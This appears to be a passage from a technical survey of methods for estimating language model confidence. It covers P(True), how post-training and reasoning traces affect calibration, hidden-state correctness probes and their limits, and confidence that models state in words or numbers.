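With P(True), the model evaluates each answer separately, so alternative answers don't have to share probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's average P(True) fell only from 79% to 75% as the number of correct answers rose from one to six. If sequence probability were split evenly among six correct answers, each would get at most 17%.

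Some replies begin with a formatting mark or a special thinking token, so *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) searches for the first position where the verdict appears. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. The division in step 4 can also hide the fact that the model was unlikely to give either verdict. If "True" has probability 0.03 and "False" 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though the probability of some other token was 0.96. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes replies in which neither word is among the top predicted tokens.

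The original experiments used four of Anthropic's language models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in a missing word, GSM8K and programming. With no worked examples from the task, P(True) noticeably separated the largest model's right answers from its wrong ones, but the values were poorly calibrated and often close to 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also improved performance, though less on GSM8K and programming.

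Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than the rest, and the advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues saw this as a sign that, as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. However, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. A model is also likely to judge its own mistakes plausible.

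Later results vary widely. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC for P(True) of 0.92 with a DeepSeek model and 0.96 with a Sonnet model on TriviaQA. The test had only 99 questions, and DeepSeek got nine of them wrong, so its AUROC depends on how those nine answers ranked against the correct ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested a similar true-or-false check on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the small model Phi-2, the check had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.13 for average log probability. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the check was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.32 to 0.34, though average log probability was worse at 0.38.

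On questions about data tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that confidence from token probabilities had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. For one of them, a Gemini model, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the same task. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on long-form scientific questions and found that many gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to correctness.

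One plausible reason for the spread is that a one-token verdict doesn't let the model write out intermediate steps. A model can recognise a familiar trivia answer immediately, but checking a figure computed from a table requires redoing the computation. If so, P(True) is a reasonable choice for short factual answers but a poor one for answers that take several steps to verify.

### What post-training does to calibration

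Kadavath and colleagues' main results are for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, which usually includes instruction tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce replies people prefer.

There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to damage calibration. Pre-training penalises a model for putting too much or too little probability on the next token, which pushes its probabilities towards the true frequencies. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the preferred reply and gives no credit for keeping probability on alternatives that might have been right.

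OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the effect widely known by showing that the model was well calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites it as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. The damage may be easy to repair, however. When Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. They cautioned that more intensive training might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

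Token probabilities are also much more reliable in some models than in others. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. It tested each model in three forms: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template, the format that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. The table gives the ECE.

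| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same three steps, while calibration worsened. Post-training itself caused most of this decline, and the chat template caused much less. The larger model in each family ended up better calibrated. Gemma 3 4B's final ECE of 0.42 is almost exactly its error rate, as expected if the chosen letter nearly always has a probability close to 1.

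P(True) was also less well calibrated after post-training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to judge each of the four options in turn, the average ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the post-trained models with the chat template. Part of this depends on who appears to have given the answer. When the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, P(True) was 0.16 higher on average and the ECE was 0.10 higher. For GPT-5.2, both increases were 0.08.

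This suggests that presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it is an easy way to improve confidence estimates. But all of these comparisons use ECE and the Brier score, so they don't show how much post-training harms the ranking of answers by confidence. If post-training preserves that ranking, a user with labelled data can recalibrate the scores.

### Scores over a reasoning trace

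A reasoning model's chain of thought, or trace, has usually determined the final answer before the model states it. If the last line of working is "12 − 5 = 7", the final "7" will have a probability near 1 even if 12 and 5 were the wrong numbers to subtract. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration by sampling answers and found that chain-of-thought reasoning spoiled the good calibration of base models.

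Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared scores over the final answer with scores over everything the model wrote. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematical word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard. With the arithmetic mean, the whole-trace score had a lower ECE for all 15 combinations of model and dataset, though some of the confidence intervals overlapped. Four of the 15 show the pattern:

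| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, whole trace | ECE, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.190 |

The result holds less clearly for the geometric mean. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, the whole-trace score had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.028 for the answer tokens.

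For the Qwen model, the answer-token ECE equals the error rate to three decimals, so the score was almost always 1. The whole-trace average is lower because a trace contains many uncertain word choices, and this better matches the accuracy of a model that is sometimes wrong. But the average barely changes with difficulty. If Llama-3.2-3B was overconfident throughout, its mean whole-trace score was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.89 on GSMHard, even though its accuracy fell from 78% to 26%.

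The trace of token probabilities carries some information about whether an answer is right. Ma and colleagues plotted the average token probability as the text progressed, and the curves for right and wrong answers began together and then separated. Their main comparison uses calibration error rather than AUROC, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from this difference rather than from lower average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has much the same findings, the same methods and much of the same wording, including a nearly identical opening sentence. It is very probably the same study under another title and shouldn't count as a replication.

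Ma and colleagues also tested a form of P(True) that adds the true-or-false question to the end of the original conversation, so the model doesn't have to process the whole exchange again. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% and matched or improved the ECE in 10 of 15 cases. The ECE result is surprising given the finding that models are more overconfident about answers in their own turn. On GSM8K, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ECE was 0.14 higher on average for such answers, but the difference was close to zero for two of their six models. Because the effect varies by model, this form of P(True) is worth testing on each model before use.

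Their other method, Monte Carlo dropout, requires full access. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, normally only during training. Ma and colleagues left it on while the model reread a finished trace several times, which gave slightly different distributions $P_1, \dots, P_T$ for each answer token. They measured the disagreement as the entropy $H$ of the average distribution minus the average entropy:

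$$D = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

Confidence is $1 - D$, cut off at zero and averaged over the answer tokens. On GSMHard, this method had the lowest ECE for all five models, between 0.03 and 0.19. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers used 100 labelled examples to choose the dropout rate for each model and dataset, but did not tune the token scores. The dropout rate matters a great deal. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, increasing it from 0.10 to 0.15 raised the ECE on those 100 examples from 0.16 to 0.51.

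Ordinary recalibration on labelled data also reduced the ECE of the answer-token scores in every case, often with as few as 50 examples, but the fitted mappings did not transfer reliably. One fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same dataset by 0.46.

### Counting divergent tokens

Li and colleagues question whether the probabilities in a trace are needed. An earlier method, UQAC, uses attention weights to trace the answer back to the reasoning tokens that influenced it, then multiplies those tokens' probabilities. When Li and colleagues replaced these probabilities with one constant for each model and dataset, calibration generally improved. With a constant $c$ and $S$ selected tokens, the score is $c^S$, so the useful information was in the number of tokens. At $c = 0.95$, five tokens give 0.77 and twenty give 0.36.

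Their own method, divergent token confidence, counts places where two models disagree:

1. The first model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A second model reads the same trace and computes its own next-token distribution at every position.
3. For each position, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is $D$ above with $T = 2$.
4. It counts the positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold chosen for the model family on a small validation set.

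The simpler version of the score is $0.95 - 0.09m$ for $m$ such tokens, and it stays at 0.05 for ten or more. Three divergent tokens give a confidence of 0.68.

Across eight open models and four sets of mathematics problems, this score had an average ECE of 13.0%, compared with 39.3% for the geometric mean over the full trace and 42.4% for the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean's ECE stayed between 37% and 45% whether the model solved 9% of the problems or 89%. A model with 89% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 11 points, so the test traces probably included about as many wrong answers as right ones. On such a set, a score that ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 has a built-in advantage over one that is nearly always above 0.9. For the same reason, these figures aren't comparable with those of Ma and colleagues.

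The count does carry information, since accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of divergent tokens rose. But reducing the trace to a few special tokens may not be necessary. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which evaluates the quality of models' reasoning, computes confidence from the least probable 10% of tokens in a trace. Using the average log probability of the full trace instead gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.98.

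The method can also count divergent tokens without the first model's probabilities. It runs two outside models from the same family on the trace and counts the tokens where they disagree. For DeepSeek-V3.2, combining this count with the model's stated confidence lowered the average ECE from 32–40% to 14–16%. The method still requires the text of the trace, so it cannot be used with models whose providers hide the reasoning.

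## Confidence from hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain information about the correctness of its answers that does not appear in its output. Researchers usually extract this information by training a probe.

### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe takes hidden states as input and estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save its answers.
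2. Grade each answer as correct ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$).
3. Choose a layer and a token position, and save the hidden state $h$ found there for each answer.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the grades from the hidden states.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The score is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state, typically a few thousand. The fit minimises

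$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from memorising the training answers when there are more dimensions than answers. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

This is logistic recalibration with thousands of inputs instead of one. As in the one-input case, the scores $c_i$ add up to the number of correct answers at the best value of $b$, so the probe's average confidence on its training data equals the model's accuracy on that data. Stated confidence and token probabilities aren't guaranteed to match accuracy in this way unless someone recalibrates them. The difference in ECE between a probe and a raw score therefore partly reflects the probe's training on correctness labels.

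Researchers usually try many layers because the choice affects the results. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on layers 19 to 24 of a 36-layer model ranked answers best. The token position determines what a probe can detect. At the last token of the question, a probe can only estimate whether the model will succeed, so it gives every answer to that question the same score. At the end of the answer, it can also use what the model wrote. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) got the strongest signal from the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Olympia" in a full sentence about Zeus.

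A probe can pool hidden states from many token positions instead of using just one. Mean pooling averages the hidden states over all tokens. Attention pooling learns which tokens should count more. Covariance pooling, which Sarfati and colleagues preferred for their main result, measures how pairs of learned features vary together across the text.

Tests of these probes are easy to get wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) describes errors that inflated his earlier results. He had split the data at random, so related examples from the same source item ended up in both the training and test sets. Splitting by question prevents this. In another test, the probe was meant to predict correctness before the model answered, but for 56% of the answers, the text the probe read already stated the correct conclusion. Such a probe can still be used to score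 finished answers, but the result doesn't support a claim that it predicts correctness in advance.

Correctness labels can also be misleading. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of Kirin's answers to GSM8K problems were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished solutions, so a probe trained on the original labels would partly learn to predict length.

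### From P(IK) to density scores

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", alongside P(True) in 2022. They sampled 30 answers to each question, added an extra output to the model, and trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the target was two thirds. Training changed the whole model, not just a classifier on top, although surveys often list P(IK) with the probes. The predictions worked well on the training task and partly carried over to other tasks, but they were poorly calibrated there. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

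Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model itself. The statements covered topics such as cities, animals and inventions. On a topic left out of training, the network labelled 71% to 83% of the statements correctly, depending on the language model. Most of the statements came from the researchers, so the network learned to judge whether a given sentence was true, which is not quite the same as judging whether the language model's own answer was right.

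Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one in "No" ($x^-$). After subtracting the average hidden state of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" don't give the two apart, it looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

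$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second discourages assigning 0.5 to everything, because the pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. But the pair 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01, so the method divides the texts into two groups without identifying which group is true. Someone still has to determine that. On average, the method was 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

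Density scores also avoid correctness labels, but rest on a different idea, that a model is less reliable on inputs unlike those it has seen. Researchers first used them to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. The user collects hidden states from a reference set of ordinary texts, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures how far a new hidden state lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

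$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the states normally vary in each direction, unlike ordinary distance. A shift of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but 4 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimating the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, because with 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Ren and colleagues applied the method to translation and summarisation in 2022. They also subtracted the distance to a broad background set, so that the score reflects what is unusual for the task rather than for text in general.

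Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. A question about a popular misconception can lie close to the centre of the reference set, and the model may still get it wrong. In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed a version that computes distances for every token at several layers and feeds them to a small regression trained on graded answers, which makes it a correctness probe with distances as inputs.

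### Semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, but it needs perhaps ten answers to every question. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict it from a single pass:

1. Sample several answers to each training question and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Find the threshold that best divides the values into a low group and a high group, by minimising the squared distances to the two group averages.
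3. Generate one more answer to each question and save a hidden state, either just before the answer begins or near its end.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which group the question belongs to.

If the entropies are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the threshold falls between 0.2 and 1.4. The sampling happens only during training. For a new question, the model generates one answer, or none if the probe uses the state before the answer.

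Training these probes requires no graded answers, which helps when reference answers are hard to obtain. Kossen and colleagues also found that the probes generally transferred to new question sets better than probes trained on correctness, though correctness probes tended to do better on the questions they were trained for. One plausible reason is that grades depend on a particular dataset's facts and grading rules, while disagreement among samples is a property of the model. The probes mostly performed worse than semantic entropy itself, as expected of an approximation. They also miss the same errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so even a perfect probe would rate the question as safe.

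### CCPS and EAGLE

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, test how easily a small change to the hidden state would change the answer. Their method, CCPS, starts from the last layer's hidden state $h$ for each answer token $t$ and pushes it in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. If $u_k$ is the vector that the output layer uses to compute the logit of token $k$, that direction is

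$$\sum_k \pi_k u_k - u_t$$

scaled to length 1. CCPS takes five steps in this direction, of size 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and recomputes the token probabilities after each.

Suppose the chosen token leads the runner-up by 3 logits. If each unit of movement narrows the lead by 0.3, the runner-up overtakes at a distance of 10, and CCPS detects the change at 12. If each unit narrows it by 0.6, the runner-up overtakes at 5, and CCPS detects the change at 8. The initial lead is the same in both cases, but the chosen token is more stable in the first. CCPS turns such measurements into features for each token, along with others such as the entropy before any push. It then trains a small neural network on graded answers to convert these features into a confidence score.

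The researchers trained CCPS on other question sets and tested it on MMLU with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, its ECE was between 0.058 and 0.065 and its AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83. When the models had to write out their answers, the ECE stayed below 0.09, but the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.71. For two of the four models, another method, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers, ranked the written answers better. With the largest model, that method did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.52), which inflates CCPS's average improvement over it. The original entropy, which can be computed without perturbation, was among the most useful features.

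Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, combine stated confidence with hidden states. Their method, EAGLE, asks the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9. It takes the hidden state at the position where the rating will appear, from each of the last $k$ layers, and passes each one through the output layer as if it were the final state. It then averages the resulting logits and computes the expected rating:

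$$z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l} z^{(l)}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{s=0}^{9} s \cdot \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{s'=0}^{9} e^{z_{s'}}}$$

Dividing by 9 puts the score between 0 and 1. EAGLE doesn't train a classifier, though Xiao and colleagues tuned its settings on separate data.

On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, EAGLE had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.233 for P(True), but its AUROC was only 0.615, barely above P(True)'s 0.606. On MMLU, both its ECE (0.004) and its AUROC (0.551) were lower still. Scores like these match the model's overall accuracy but do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

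Averaging over layers may work mainly by reducing overconfidence. If the logit for a rating of 9 is four higher than the logit for a rating of 5 at the last layer, and the two are equal at an earlier layer, averaging the layers gives a gap of two. Dividing the last layer's logits by a temperature of 2 would give the same gap. Consistent with this explanation, using the last layer alone in an ablation raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.017 to 0.188. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to richer information in the earlier layers. Comparing layer averaging with a fitted temperature would help to test their explanation.

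### Do hidden states reveal more than the output?

Probing papers often claim that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its output does. Sarfati and colleagues argue this using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. The model reads a question and some articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a stated probability. On 302 questions with ten answers each, a probe at layer 21 had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%.

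The researchers conclude that overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report. However, the AUROC was 0.76 for both scores. The stated probability ranked the answers as well as the probe did, so all the probe added was a better scale, which it learned from labels. Ordinary recalibration might have done the same for the stated probability, but the main comparison doesn't include it. The researchers also seem to have picked the probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and pooling method by looking at results on the test questions, which would make 0.044 slightly optimistic. (The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, and Eternis, which made the forecaster.)

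Their other experiments support the claim better. On two general-purpose models, the probe ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC gain remained at 0.11 after the researchers removed answers whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left only 423 answers, too few to confirm a gain. On competition mathematics, a probe on the hidden state just before the final answer performed far better than token probabilities.

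### Length, wording and difficulty

A probe's advantage over other methods means little if a predictor that needs much less compute predicts correctness equally well. The table compares probes with such predictors that researchers have tested on the same answers.

| Task and model | Cheaper predictor | Its AUROC | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, Eternis-Forecaster 8B (Sarfati and colleagues) | Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 |
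| Forecasting, GLM-4.5-Air (Sarfati and colleagues) | Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Sarfati and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Logic puzzles, first set, Ouro-RLTT (Kirin) | Token probabilities | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Logic puzzles, second set, Ouro-RLTT (Kirin) | Token probabilities and question features | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen3 8B (Subhnil and colleagues) | Eleven features of the text | 0.77 | 0.81 |

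The largest leads are over token probabilities alone, and the smallest are mostly over predictors that use the question or the text. The tasks differ too much for the table to prove this pattern, but Kirin's experiments show it within one model.

Ouro-RLTT is a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic puzzles and applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But prompt length and the number of steps in the proof, which contain no information about the model's reasoning, reached 0.686 on the same answers.

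He then wrote 1,164 harder puzzles and added simple facts about each question to the baseline. The probe now scored 0.683 and the baseline 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing.

Question difficulty can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, because the probe could also distinguish between correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In 73 such pairs, it gave the correct answer a higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. But the signal was also present in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Both mostly detected answers that would reach a conclusion too early. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise.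 On GSM8K, and on a related model, the results for such pairs were consistent with chance.

The text of a finished solution is also informative. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on eleven features of the reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The probe's AUROC was higher than the classifier's by no more than 0.04, below the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction.

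Difficulty may also account for part of the results of Sarfati and colleagues. Probes on the forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun reasoning. The forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the supplied articles contained the answer and at most 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether they did. The mathematics test combined problems from the AMC, an American school competition, with much harder ones from the AIME, its next round, and telling the two apart would raise a probe's AUROC.

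For many uses this doesn't matter. For example, a system that sends risky questions to a person benefits from knowing which questions are hard. But it matters when choosing between several answers to one question, and it affects how well a probe works on new material.

### Transfer to new data

A probe is most useful if it still works on questions unlike its training data. The results of CCPS on MMLU are encouraging, and so are the forecasting probe's results on two other news sources. The forecasting probe's ECE was 0.064 on the first source and 0.140 on the second, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence, though its calibration still worsened noticeably on the second. Another test used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. A probe trained on ordinary mathematics problems ranked this model's answers to competition problems better than the alternatives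 did, but recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

Computer code is a harder test. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, 2026) had models write programs and then judge in one word whether each program was correct. They trained one probe to predict whether this verdict was right and another to predict whether the program was correct. They then changed either the programming language or the benchmark, switching between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries). "Confidence" below is the model's probability for its verdict when predicting whether the verdict was right, and its probability for "Yes" when predicting whether the program was correct. The figures are AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

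| Training → test | Verdict right: probe | Verdict right: confidence | Program right: probe | Program right: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.761 | 0.644 | 0.878 | 0.759 |
| Different language | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| LiveCodeBench → same | 0.699 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.815 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| BigCodeBench → same | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.688 | 0.648 |
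| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.669 | 0.697 | 0.815 |

The probes were ahead in every test that resembled their training data. They lost most of that lead across languages, and the verdict probe fell to about chance across benchmarks. The program probe transferred better, but after training on BigCodeBench it did much worse on LiveCodeBench than plain confidence, which needs almost no fitting and so depends little on the training data. Orgad and colleagues had found similar limits on general questions, and concluded that models represent correctness in several task-specific ways instead of one universal way.

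Problem difficulty again explains much of the transfer to new programming languages, because the probes were mostly identifying problems that the model tended to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.64 in a new language, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all problems.

The results for the study's other model, gpt-oss-20b, are better evidence for the claim about hidden states. The model's verdict probability was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.54, while the verdict probe reached 0.77 in the same language and 0.67 in a new one, so the hidden states clearly contained information that the output probability did not. However, the researchers prevented this reasoning model from reasoning before its verdict, which probably made the output less informative than usual.

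### Errors that probes miss

An AUROC gives no indication of which errors a probe catches. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the failures of two Qwen3 reasoning models by restarting the model from many points in each failed solution and counting how often it recovered. They distinguished three types:

- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the start.
- In a near miss, it can still succeed from every point tested, so another attempt might work.
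- In a single-step failure, it can succeed up to some step, such as a sign error, and almost never afterwards.

Their correctness probe was well calibrated overall, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it accepted 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's single-step failures, a similar share of its capability gaps, and 47% of its near misses. The probe could accept these errors and still be well calibrated because most of the model's solutions were correct, so high scores were usually justified.

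Inconveniently, the probe was best at catching the failures that a simple retry might fix. This may be because a model that has adopted a false premise reasons smoothly from it, while a model that narrowly misses the right answer shows signs of uncertainty until the end.

The pattern also depends on the probe's training. The correctness probe scored a single-step failure above a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but had the recovery rates of failed solutions as its training labels, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. If a probe fails to detect something, that does not necessarily mean the hidden states lack the information.

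Finding the faulty step was harder still. In ten attempts on the smaller model, a probe trained to find it never beat a rule that guessed a late step based on the solution's length. Noisy labels may partly explain this, since the recovery rate at each point came from only 4 to 16 restarts.

### Does a probe track truth or a correlate?

All of this supports the general objection that a probe learns whatever predicts its labels, which may not be truth or the model's assessment of it. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that probes trained on true and false statements often failed on versions of those statements with "not" inserted. A probe that detected truth should have reversed its judgement.

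The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues is just as vulnerable. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy its loss function equally well. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, the method often learned to detect which word had been added.

One reply is that more varied training data can rule out some correlates. Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe trained on both plain and negated statements could separate true from false in both. Another reply is that a confidence score only has to predict correctness, so a correlate is good enough if it holds for new questions. This is fair when users can keep checking the probe against fresh labels, but the code results show the risk of relying on a correlate without those checks.

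A third reply is to intervene in the model. If shifting the hidden states along a direction changes the model's judgement, that direction helps cause the judgement. Marks and Tegmark did this in 2023 and got models to treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Campos and colleagues tested whether such directions also make better probes. They copied part of the model's hidden state from its judgement of one program into its judgement of another, and searched for a six-dimensional subspace that, when copied, changed the second verdict to match the first. A probe restricted to that subspace reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe. Probes restricted to random six-dimensional subspaces reached 0.48 to 0.61, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer dimensions.

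The advantage didn't extend to gpt-oss-20b, where the ordinary probe did slightly better, or to predicting whether the program itself was correct. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the six dimensions transferred the verdict more than 90% of the time, so these dimensions controlled what the model said about a program. But a probe on them predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, barely better than chance.

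## Confidence the model states in words or numbers

The most direct way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. This requires only text access and usually adds a few tokens to the reply. But the model generates the score the same way it generates any other text, so the score may not match the confidence estimated from the answer's token probabilities or the model's hidden states.

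### Ways of asking

The table shows five formats, with replies a model might give to the question about Zeus's city.

| Format | Sample prompt | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| One number with the answer | Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct. | Olympia, 0.9 |
| A number asked for afterwards | The proposed answer is Olympia. How likely is it to be correct, from 0 to 1? | 0.85 |
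| Several candidates | Give your three best guesses and the probability that each is correct. | Olympia 0.6, Corinth 0.2, Athens 0.1 |
| Full distribution | Divide a probability of 1 among Olympia, Corinth, Athens and "none of the above". | Olympia 0.6, Corinth 0.2, Athens 0.05, none of the above 0.15 |
| A phrase | Give your best guess and say if it is almost certain, likely, unlikely or almost impossible. | Olympia, likely |

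A user can ask for a confidence score after the model answers, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, ask in a new conversation and call the method self-probing. They reason that people find mistakes more easily in someone else's answer than in their own, and that the same may be true of models.

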